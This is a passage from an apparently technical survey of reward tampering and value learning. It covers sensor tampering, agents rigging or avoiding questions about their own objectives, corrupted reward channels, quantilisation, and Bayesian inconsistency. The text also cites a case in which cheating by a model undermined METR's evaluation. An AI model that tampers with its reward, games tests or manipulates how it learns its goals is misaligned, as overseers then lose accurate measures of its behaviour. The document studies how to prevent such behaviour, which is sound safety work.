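Every utility function consistent with a reward of r gives s the value r, so their average is also r. The value of an action is therefore Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r, which is its expected reward. The prior over utility functions no longer appears in this formula, and the agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. This holds for any countable class of utility functions, including all computable ones under a universal prior. A broad class even makes tampering easier to justify, because it always contains a utility function that fits the forged reward.

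For example, suppose a chess agent is two-thirds sure that losing is worth −1 and one-third sure that it is worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to read +1, the reading eliminates the more probable hypothesis and the agent expects a value of 1, so it chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter point out that inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness. The evidence there is the person's choices, and the agent may distort its view of them until they favor an objective that is easier to satisfy.

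### Cake or death

An agent can bias its own learning by choosing which questions to ask, without tampering with its sensors. Armstrong imagines an agent that thinks baking someone a cake and killing people are equally likely to be its correct goal. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if that goal is correct. Before acting, it can ask which goal is correct, and the answer settles the question.

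Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present values. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake a cake or kill three people, and it counts either result at half its value, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. Dewey's rule corrects this mistake by judging each result by what the agent will have learned by then. An agent that has heard "cake" will value a cake fully, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

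However, Dewey's rule fails when the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it has worked out that the person will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves its values evenly split between cake and death and leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. The agent avoids the question and kills three people. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and it would go to great lengths to hear the answer.

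The agent knows what it would learn but doesn't update its beliefs to match. Bayes' rule excludes this for ordinary facts, since someone who is certain that tomorrow's forecast will convince her of rain should be convinced today. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the expected future probability of each utility function must equal its present probability.

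Even that isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of the easy option and doesn't yet know whether that is cakes or deaths, but will find out before it acts. It expects a value of 1.5. A reliable source would tell it that the moral option is the hard one, which would reduce its expected value to 1, so it avoids the source. Yet hearing this would leave the probability of each goal at one half. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are easy".

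### The consistency condition

Everitt and Hutter turn this principle into a test that the agent applies to its own actions. An action passes if, for every state s that it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

where C(r | s) is the total prior weight of the utility functions that give s the value r. If the travel assistant edits the app and books a miserable trip, B gives five stars a probability of one, while C might give it 5 per cent. The two disagree, so the assistant may not take that action. Everitt and Hutter assume that B and C agree whenever the sensor is honest, which means that honest actions pass. The designers don't have to list the ways of tampering or work out which part of the agent's internal state represents the sensor.

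The proof that this removes the motive to tamper takes two steps. For an action that passes, average the agent's later belief in u over the rewards it expects:

Σ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = Σ C(u) × C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The terms B(r | s) and C(r | s) cancel because they are equal, and C(r | s, u) adds up to one over all rewards. The expected belief in each utility function therefore stays at C(u), and the value of the action becomes

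V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The reward no longer appears, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The chess agent now values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and a neutral position at 0, so it tries not to lose. It can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make you believe there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should.

The proof holds for any prior that meets the condition, but only for a single action followed by a single reward. The agent then has no motive to tamper, but tampering is still possible. For example, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in a position to which every candidate utility function assigns 0.

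### Specifying the prior over utility functions

The constrained agent needs a prior C(u) that agrees with its predictions of honest rewards. How to specify one is an open question, and Everitt and Hutter discuss three approaches.

Designers could derive C from B by placing the agent in states where they know the sensor is accurate, such as a laboratory, and solving for the weights that reproduce the predicted rewards. In a small simulation with ten utility functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states of this kind were enough to recover C accurately. A reward maximiser in the same simulation always chose a state with a rigged sensor, whereas under most settings every action that passed the constrained agent's test left the sensor accurate. The number of states with a sensor known to be accurate must be at least the number of utility functions divided by the number of reward levels,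 so no finite number would determine a prior over infinitely many utility functions.

Designers could also start from C and derive B, but they would then have to specify how every condition of the sensor distorts the reward. The consistency condition was meant to make that specification unnecessary. Designers who could write it could simply have the agent maximise the undistorted reward.

The approach closest to a universal prior uses one universal prior over environments for B and another over computable utility functions for C, in the hope that the two agree closely enough. Everitt and Hutter suggest this but don't prove that it works, and they leave open how well the theorem holds if the two agree only approximately.

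A broad class causes a further problem because it includes utility functions that value tampering for its own sake. One of these gives each state whatever value the sensor reports, so it fits every reward the agent receives, corrupted or not. Everitt and Hutter suggest that this function's prior weight may be too small to matter. That is doubtful, since a universal prior probably favours objectives about signals over objectives about the world.

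They also suggest a narrower class, in which a utility function scores each small piece of the state description the same way and adds up the scores. A sensor is a small piece, so rigging it would change the total only slightly. This assumes the description is laid out like the real world and that people care about all parts of the world roughly equally. The class would fit the traveller badly, because she cares much more about her own trip than about most other things.

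### Corruption that the agent does not cause

Everitt and Hutter assume that the reward signal is accurate unless the agent tampers with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. It starts from the standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. It adds a corruption function, which determines the reward the agent observes in each state given the true one. The agent sees only the observed reward, but its performance is measured by the true reward it collects. Its regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the whole problem.

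The model covers software bugs as well as tampering. An agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but it lost every race. A household robot might short-circuit its sensor by standing in the shower and get the maximum reading. Unlike random noise, errors like these don't average out, because the same state gives the same false reading every time. Tests of AI systems can go wrong in a similar way, because a system that cheats may pass a task's check without doing the task. In June 2026, cheating affected the organisation METR's measurement of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and METR called the resulting figures not robust.

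If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in all cases. The proof reverses both functions at once. Let rewards be evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Take any problem with true reward R(s) and corruption function c, and build a mirror problem with true reward 1 − R(s) and corruption function c′(s, x) = c(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror problem is

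c′(s, 1 − R(s)) = c(s, R(s))

which is the same as in the original. The agent therefore sees the same things and acts in the same way in both problems, but its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step.

Suppose that over 100 days the best policy for the travel assistant earns 90 and the worst earns 10. In the mirror problem, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 90. If the assistant earns G in the original, it earns 100 − G in the mirror, so its regret is 90 − G in the original and G − 10 in the mirror. These add up to 80, so at least one is 40 or more. Applying the same argument to the problem with the largest gap between the best and worst policies shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

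The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's prior, so it applies to any agent that faces a class this broad. A universal prior excludes none of these problems, because every function on a finite set of states is computable. It favours uncorrupted channels, since "the observed reward is the true reward" is a short rule, and the agent will do well if that rule is true. The mirror problem may take only a few more bits to describe, and no observation counts against it, just as no behaviour could rule out that a person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always plans badly.

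### Why Bayesian updating is not enough

Designers usually know something about how corruption occurs. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states, such as those in the laboratory, are safe, and that at most q of the others, called risky states, give false reward readings. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are plentiful. At most a tenth of the risky states have a true reward below 0.1, at most half below 0.5, and so on.

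Even so, a Bayesian agent can fail almost completely. Everitt and colleagues prove that for n risky states, of which two or more may be corrupt, there is a class of such problems in which the agent's average regret approaches

1 − 1/n

With 100 risky states, that is 0.99. The result holds for an agent that maximises observed reward, and also for one that treats the readings as evidence and maximises expected true reward. For the second agent, the result requires a prior that gives every problem in the class some weight and, in at least one problem, leads the agent to strictly prefer a single state after visiting every state. Almost all priors meet this second requirement, except very uniform ones.

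To see why, suppose the traveller stays in 100 hotels, at most two of which give false ratings. The hotels' true values run from 0.01 to 1. After she has tried them all, the assistant settles on one, say the hotel rated 1. But the ratings would be the same if that hotel were really worth 0.01 and the hotel rated 0.01 were really worth 1. The assistant would still make the same choice, and the traveller would lose 0.99 every night from then on. Further stays can't reveal the error, because the assistant sees a hotel's rating only when she stays there.

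This is a worst-case result. If the two false ratings fell on random hotels, the assistant's favourite would be falsely rated only 2 per cent of the time. But, in line with Goodhart's law, an agent that searches for high readings will tend to end up in a state where the high reading is false. The theorem covers broad priors in general, including a universal prior limited to these problems, unless that prior leaves the best hotels exactly tied. Giving more hypotheses positive weight doesn't help, because the class already contains the true problem.

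### Feedback about other states

The assistant would do better if it could learn about one hotel while the traveller stays in another. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. In each state, the agent receives a report about the reward of that state or another, and the report can be false only if the agent's current state is corrupt.

Their smallest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. Suppose an ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also be 0 and 0 if the second state is corrupt, or 1 and 1 if the first one is. The agent can rule out only 1 and 0. With decoupled feedback, the agent can observe both rewards from each state. If it observes 0 and 1 from both states, it can be sure those are the true rewards, because any other answer would require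 both states to be corrupt.

An agent can work out a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. With two corrupt states, five observing states are enough, since at least three of them give the true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state meets this condition, the agent can learn all the true rewards in finite expected time. A Bayesian agent's average regret then falls to zero, for any countable class of problems and any prior that gives each problem some weight.

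The time may be finite but very long. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random. For 100 states, 10 actions and at most 5 steps on average between any two states, the bound is about 2 × 10^17 steps.

The result also shows which kinds of feedback are safest against faulty sensors. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if there is no corruption. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because her actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Suppose that in one place the assistant always misreads the traveller's choice as a wish to stay there. If it considers a working sensor more likely than a faulty one, and observations from other places give it no evidence either way, it will keep her there forever. Stories and evaluations from a supervisor back in the laboratory can both realistically meet the condition, because both can cover almost any situation, and stories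 are available in many places.

A majority vote doesn't help when the person's judgement is at fault. If the traveller prefers confident wrong answers, she will prefer them wherever she is when the assistant asks, and all five reports will contain the same error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

### Choosing at random among good options

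When cross-checking is impossible, an agent can reduce the damage by optimising less hard. In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, an agent picks at random from its best options instead of taking the very best. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent visits every state and then chooses one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ.

Take the 100 hotels again, at most two of them with false ratings, and set δ to 0.86. Since high rewards are plentiful, at least 14 hotels have ratings that high. At least 12 of them are honest, so the assistant picks an honest one with a probability of at least about 0.86, and that hotel is worth at least 0.86. Its expected reward is therefore at least 0.74 a night, and its regret is at most about 0.26 instead of 0.99. With the best choice of δ, the general bound for q corrupt states out of n is

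1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this comes to about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
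|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which favours the highest observed reward | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax, which favours higher observed rewards but tries all actions | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantiliser did much better when there were several good tiles, but its results varied widely between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt one. With a single goal tile, the quantiliser set to 0.8 was little better than Q-learning. The bound doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes that good states are plentiful.

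Randomness alone doesn't give the same protection. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that sometimes acts at random will still end up there nearly every time. Sampling from complete policies can fail for a similar reason, because many high-scoring policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore group policies by the states that supply their reward before sampling. This requires estimating every policy's value, so they present the general version as a theoretical device. Quantilisation limits how much the agent loses by relying on wrong readings, but it doesn't teach the agent anything new about the objective.

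### Learning processes that an agent can bias

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies tampering by any agent that learns its objective while pursuing it. It defines a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given everything the agent has done and seen. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which brings an easy reward of 10, or a doctor, which brings 1. Whichever parent the child asks first decides the career.

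They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions changes the reward function it expects to end up with. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it picks its career by picking a parent. They call a process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change, as when the parents always agree. An uninfluenceable process is never riggable, but a process can be influenceable without being riggable. If each parent is independently equally likely to say either career, the child's expected reward function is the same whichever parent it asks, although its choice of parent may decide its career.

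Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of this example, in which each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as the correct reward.

| What the parents will say | Value the agent expects | True value | Value for a corrected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
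| Both the same, banker or doctor equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent already knows that the mother will say "banker", but it still walks over to hear her say it before collecting the money. In the second, it avoids asking so that it can keep counting the money at half value. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer.

An agent with a riggable learning process may choose actions that are certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. In the first case, if asking the mother subtracts an extra 1 from the reward under both careers, the child will still ask her and get 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor, even though asking the father would have been better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions produces such a choice.

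An agent can still manipulate a learning process that isn't riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if its side loses, without affecting which side it plays. White's victory is the goal half the time either way, so the process isn't riggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward and then loses.

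Armstrong and colleagues show that breadth formally closes this gap. For any process that isn't riggable, a large enough class of environments, such as all deterministic ones, allows an uninfluenceable process with the same expected reward function after every history. But an agent with the new process behaves exactly the same, so the chess player would still lose on purpose. The new process is uninfluenceable because it uses different reward functions. For the child, these include one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which nobody had in mind. A broader class can therefore make a learning process formally uninfluenceable without making it any safer.

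The corrected agent in the table learns a counterfactual objective, the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, in this case going straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with asking an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that about what they would have written. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable, whatever the prior over environments. However, designers have to define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. They also can't let people adjust the process while it runs, because a process that people can change is almost certainly riggable.

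### Universal agents with a given utility function

None of these theorems requires a universal prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses one over environments but takes the objective as given. Its agent is a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function over complete histories of actions and observations, so it doesn't need a reward channel. Corruption is still a risk, since a rigged camera would also change the history.

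Some programs in a universal prior stop producing output, so some probability goes missing at each step, and an agent that cares about whole histories must decide what the missing probability means. Many researchers treat it as the chance that the agent dies, which requires a utility for histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop when the agent would die. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, where the program has stopped making predictions and anything might follow. The agent then considers every way of filling in the missing probability and assumes the worst one.

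The death and ignorance readings can lead to opposite choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and the weight halves at each later step. On the death reading, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky action is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe action. On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst possible rewards once the predictions break off. The lowest reward in the example is 1, so the agent assumes a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The risky action is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it.

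If the lowest reward is 0, the two readings agree, because dying and receiving nothing are worth the same. Adding a constant to every reward, which is harmless in many settings, can therefore change what such an agent does.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for any continuous utility function. Continuity roughly means that events in the distant future can only slightly change a history's value. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent can press a button once and gets 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t, waiting one more step is always better. On the ignorance reading, a program can approximate the agent's expected utility from below if it can do the same for the utility function. This can fail on the death reading.

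Their theorem could also cover an agent that learns its objective, although they don't discuss this case. Dewey's rule gives each history one value, so it amounts to a single utility function over histories. If that function is continuous, an optimal policy exists. It may not be continuous if one late answer from the traveller could reverse everything the assistant had learned about her. Even when an optimal policy exists, it may avoid asking about cake.

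## Inconsistent posteriors and tempering

Even with unlimited, untampered data, Bayesian updating can converge to a false answer. A posterior is consistent at a given truth if, when that truth generates the data, the total probability of the hypotheses within any distance of it, however small, approaches one as data accumulate. Consistency depends on the size of the hypothesis class and on how the prior spreads its weight, so widening a prior can destroy it.

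### Why a countable class is safe

Bhattacharya, Pati and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers of Statistics*, a set of lecture notes, prove consistency for a finite class of hypotheses and independent observations. If t is the true hypothesis and a is a false one, the log odds between them after n observations are

log (P(a) / P(t)) + Σ log (p(xᵢ | a) / p(xᵢ | t))

The log posterior odds of an alternative a against the truth t equal their log prior odds plus a sum of log-likelihood ratios, one for each observation. The prior term never changes. By the law of large numbers, the sum falls on average by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of a from t at each observation, so the odds of a shrink towards zero. The proof fails only if t has zero prior weight or if a predicts exactly the same data as t.

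With infinitely many false hypotheses, the posterior weight of each one still goes to zero, but their combined weight might not. A theorem that Joseph Doob published in the late 1940s shows that, if different hypotheses predict different data, the posterior is consistent at every truth except possibly a set with prior probability zero. In a countable class, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, that set is empty if every hypothesis has positive prior weight, so the combined weight of the false hypotheses also goes to zero.

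Programs can be numbered, so Doob's theorem guarantees that the posterior from a universal prior converges on the truth, whatever the reference machine, as long as the observations are independent, the truth is in the class, and the data can distinguish it from the alternatives. The theorem guarantees much less for a continuous class. A smooth prior over the traveller's probability of taking a train gives every exact value a probability of zero, so her true value could be one of the exceptions the theorem allows.

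### Priors that the data never correct

For coins and dice, no such exceptions occur unless the prior excludes a region around the truth. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that they can occur when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. Suppose the assistant is learning how many days ahead the traveller books, which could be any whole number, and treats every probability distribution over whole numbers as possible. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior for this kind of problem that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4. The posterior nevertheless becomes certain of a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. Freedman later proved that, in a topological sense of "most", most pairs of a prior and a truth are inconsistent.

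Some Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at one that statisticians had proposed for practical work. The task is to find the centre of a set of measurements when the errors are symmetric but their distribution is unknown. The prior for the centre is a normal distribution. The prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over probability distributions. It is built around the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails.

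Suppose the traveller would like to leave at noon, but the trains leave at ten and two, and she takes each half the time. In the cases that Diaconis and Freedman construct, the estimate behaves for large samples as if the errors really followed the Cauchy distribution. The weight of a possible centre θ, in hours from noon, is then proportional to

Π 1 / (1 + (xᵢ − θ)²)

where each xᵢ is +2 or −2. For an even split of n bookings, this product is 25^(−n/2) at noon and 16^(−n/2) at √3 hours, or about 1.73 hours, on either side. After 100 bookings, each of those times has about five billion times the weight of noon. Each extra booking on one side multiplies the odds for that side by about 14, so the estimate keeps jumping between about 10.16 and 1.44. The plain average of her departure times would converge to noon. To complete their counterexample, Diaconis and Freedman smooth the two departure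 times into a distribution with three peaks, the highest of them in the centre.

A person whose prior expresses exactly what she believes can ignore these cases, because she gives them probability zero. Diaconis and Freedman accept this but point out that people usually have only rough opinions and choose a precise prior for mathematical convenience. They warn that in problems with many dimensions, "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They recommend generating imaginary data from various possible truths and checking whether the resulting posteriors are sensible. Designers of a value learner could do the same with simulated people whose objectives they know.

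Small details of a broad prior can decide whether the posterior is consistent. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman (1998) study a response that depends in an unknown way on a list of yes-or-no attributes. Their prior mixes models that use only the first attribute, the first two, the first three and so on. The posterior is consistent for every possible dependence if the prior inside each model is standard normal, but "inconsistency is the rule" if that prior is flat.

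### What it takes to be near the truth

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that excludes such failures. The prior must give positive probability to the set of distributions p with

D(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(x) × log (p₀(x) / p(x)) ≤ ε

for every ε above zero, where p₀ is the true distribution. For continuous data an integral replaces the sum.

This sense of "near" is demanding. Suppose the traveller books exactly 200 days ahead once in a thousand trips, and a hypothesis matches her habits closely but gives this event probability zero. Its probabilities can all be within 0.001 of the true ones, but its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, and her first booking 200 days ahead eliminates it. Freedman's prior has support everywhere only in a weaker sense, in which a neighbourhood restricts the probabilities of finitely many outcomes and leaves the rest free. The location prior fails for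 a related reason. A Dirichlet process always produces distributions concentrated on separate points, which are infinitely far in KL divergence from any smooth distribution.

*Schwartz's Theorem and weak posterior consistency* (2021) sets out the proof. If the prior gives weight to distributions arbitrarily close to the truth in KL divergence, their total weight, measured relative to the true probability of the data, falls more slowly than any exponential in n. The weight of the distributions outside a neighbourhood of the truth falls exponentially, provided a statistical test can tell them from the truth with error probabilities that shrink to zero, so their share of the posterior also goes to zero. Such tests always exist when the neighbourhood is defined by averages of bounded quantities, because a test can compare the sample average with the average that p₀ predicts. Stricter measures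 of distance need further conditions when the data are continuous. For data with countably many outcomes, such as ratings and clicks, Schwartz's condition is enough.

A universal prior meets this condition whenever the true process is computable, because it gives the truth positive weight and the truth's divergence from itself is zero. The condition matters more for practical substitutes such as Gaussian processes, which spread their weight continuously over functions and may give no weight to any single function.

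### When the class excludes the truth

If the hypothesis class does not contain the truth, the posterior can at best concentrate on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. In regular cases it does. *Criteria for posterior consistency* (2013) proves a general theorem that covers both correct and misspecified classes, but the conditions for misspecified classes are usually much stronger.

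*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) begins with two hypotheses about a coin: that it lands heads with probability 0.2, or with probability 0.8. If the coin is actually fair, the hypotheses are equally wrong, but each toss shifts the odds between them by a factor of four. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a one-in-three chance that heads and tails differ by 100 or more, which makes the odds at least 10^60 to one for one of the hypotheses. If the coin actually lands heads 60 per cent of the time, 0.8 is the KL-closest hypothesis and eventually dominates. After 50 tosses, 0.2 still has about a one-in-ten chance of being level or ahead, compared with less than one in 10,000 if the true probability of heads were 0.8.

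Their main experiment shows how a larger class can make this delay much worse. A learner predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Only the first four features matter, each with a weight of 0.1. The learner considers models that use the first p features, for p from 0 up to a maximum of 50 or 100, with a prior that favours small p only mildly. Every model assumes that the noise is the same size for every observation.

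In reality, a fair coin decides the type of each observation. On tails, the features are random and the noise has variance 1/20. On heads, all the features and the outcome are exactly zero, as they might be if a booking app recorded cancelled trips as zeros. The KL-closest hypothesis has the right four weights and a noise variance of 1/40. It makes the best predictions in the class, and its noise variance matches its actual average squared error. The zeros look harmless because they lie exactly where this hypothesis predicts.

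When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the blanks and gave every observation a noise variance of 1/40, Bayesian updating worked very well, and raising the maximum number of features from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. With the blanks, the posterior moved to models with more and more features. Up to about 100 observations, its average squared error was roughly three times that of the best hypothesis, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual ones. It eventually recovered, but this took many more observations with a maximum of 100 features than with 50. The results, averaged over 30 runs, suggest that it might never recover with infinitely many features. Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove this for regression, but Grünwald and John Langford had proved it in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

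### Good predictions from bad hypotheses

This failure doesn't contradict the theorem that a Bayesian mixture predicts almost as well as the best hypothesis in its class. The theorem scores predictions by the logarithm of the probability they give to what happens. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the mixture scored better than the best hypothesis. After about 90 observations, it was ahead by a margin that had a probability of less than one in ten trillion under the learner's own prior. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

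The mixture gained its advantage on the blanks. In a simplified version of the experiment, the overfitted models disagreed about most trips but agreed closely about the blanks, so their average confidently predicted zero there. The accuracy gained on the blanks outweighed their errors elsewhere. The posterior therefore kept its weight on a collection of hypotheses that predicted well together, although each was worse than the best single hypothesis.

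A mixture can predict better than every hypothesis in a class only if the class is non-convex, meaning that an average of its members can lie outside it. The regression class is non-convex because averages of bell curves with different centres and widths are generally not bell curves. Making it convex would require adding every such average, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical.

The class of all computable predictors, by contrast, includes every average of two of its members with computable weights, so a universal prior over predictors of feedback avoids this particular failure. A prior over objectives with a fixed error rate may still fail in this way. In the earlier examples, each objective gives the traveller's choice in a comparison a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. An even average of two objectives that disagree gives 0.5, a probability that no single objective assigns. If she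 actually chooses at random on such questions, the average has an expected log loss of one bit per answer, compared with about 1.74 bits for each objective.

A designer could replace the fixed error rate with Boltzmann rationality and allow every reward function. Any set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 then has a reward function that reproduces it, so averaging the predictions of several reward functions gives nothing that a single one couldn't. But the class also includes rewards that reproduce the person's mistakes, so the posterior would stabilize, but not on what she wants.

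### Brittleness

Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan argue that Bayesian conclusions can be fragile even when the model is almost exactly right. Their paper *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) gives an example in which the posterior estimate of a quantity is 1/2. An arbitrarily small change to the model moves the estimate close to 1, and another moves it close to 0. The changes are small in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to the same event.

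The mechanism works because any detailed record is improbable in advance. Suppose the traveller answers 100 comparisons and errs in 10 of them. Even under her true objective and the correct error rate, that sequence of answers has a probability of about 8 × 10^(−15). A slightly different model could give the sequence probability zero under the true objective and spread its probability over the other sequences. No event's probability would change by more than 8 × 10^(−15), but the traveller's answers would now rule out her true objective.

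An opponent can reply that this change has to fit data nobody has seen yet, and that no designer would make it. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan warn against dismissing such examples, because the same reasoning would dismiss Bayesian sensitivity analysis, which checks how much a conclusion depends on the prior and the model. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), a companion paper, concedes that the problem doesn't seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods and holds more generally. The theorems therefore give no special reason to prefer a narrow prior. They show that closeness in total variation is too weak a standard for an observation model, because a model can meet it and still give nearly any answer.

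### Counting each observation for less

A common remedy for both inconsistency and fragility is to trust the likelihood less. The tempered posterior, also called the fractional or generalised posterior, is

P_η(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)^η

where η, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the learner keeps its prior forever. In between, each bit of evidence counts as η bits. When the class is correct, n observations then carry roughly the information of ηn, as *Semiparametric inference using fractional posteriors* (2023) confirms for a range of problems.

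In return, consistency becomes much easier to prove. Take a comparison that the true objective predicts with probability 0.9 and a rival with 0.1. The expected factor by which one answer multiplies the rival's odds against the truth is

0.9 × (0.1 / 0.9)^η + 0.1 × (0.9 / 0.1)^η

which equals 1 at η = 1 and 0.6 at η = 1/2. Under Bayes' rule, the expected odds of a false hypothesis never fall, although its odds shrink in almost every run. With infinitely many false hypotheses, there may always be some that happen to fit the data well. At η = 1/2, their combined odds against the truth have an expected value of at most 0.6^n times the starting odds after n such comparisons, however the prior spreads its weight among them.

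The only remaining requirement is enough prior weight near the truth in KL divergence. *Bayesian sparse multiple regression for simultaneous rank reduction and variable selection* (2016) contrasts this with the usual theorems, which also need conditions on the size of the class, and credits the result to Anirban Bhattacharya, Debdeep Pati and Yun Yang (*Bayesian fractional posteriors*, 2016). In one known case the ordinary posterior is inconsistent, while the tempered posterior converges to the truth for any fixed η below 1. These guarantees suit a designer who wants a very broad prior and can't check the additional conditions.

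### Choosing the learning rate

If the class is misspecified, η may have to be well below 1, and the right value depends on the unknown truth. Putting a prior on η and learning it by Bayes' rule doesn't work. Grünwald and van Ommen found that this tends to give values near 1, because Bayes' rule favors values for which the mixture predicts well.

Their alternative, SafeBayes, tries values of η such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256. For each value and each observation, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, then the average log loss that a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior has on the current observation. It picks the η with the smallest total loss. Because it scores hypotheses one at a time, the total is not lowered when bad hypotheses predict well together.

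In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did slightly worse than Bayes' rule when the model class was correct and far better when it was not. With the blanks, it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy, which is reasonable when half of them are uninformative. It also found the right number of features quickly, and adding more features hardly affected it. In an earlier paper, Grünwald proved that the time-average of its posteriors concentrates on the KL-closest hypothesis if the prior puts enough weight there and the probabilities that any two hypotheses give an outcome differ by at most a fixed factor. The regression models don't meet the second condition. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge, in supplementary material to the published version, that no choice of η, including SafeBayes's, can handle some forms of misspecification.

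Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from the idea that the recorded data are only close to something the model could produce. Instead of conditioning on the exact data, they condition on the event that data from the model would have a distribution within some distance of the observed one. If the distance is KL divergence and its size has an exponential prior, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

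η = α / (α + n)

where α is a number the designer sets. The evidence then never counts for more than α observations, however large n becomes. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) uses total variation as the distance and approximates the result by giving some observations less weight than others.

Setting α is difficult in practice. According to *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (Li, Nguyen and Lai, 2026), the usual method repeats a computationally intensive simulation dozens of times and picks a value by rule of thumb. In the paper's experiments, coarsening was robust in many settings but failed in some simple ones, and it has no formal guarantee of correctness.

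### Tempering and the traveller's objective

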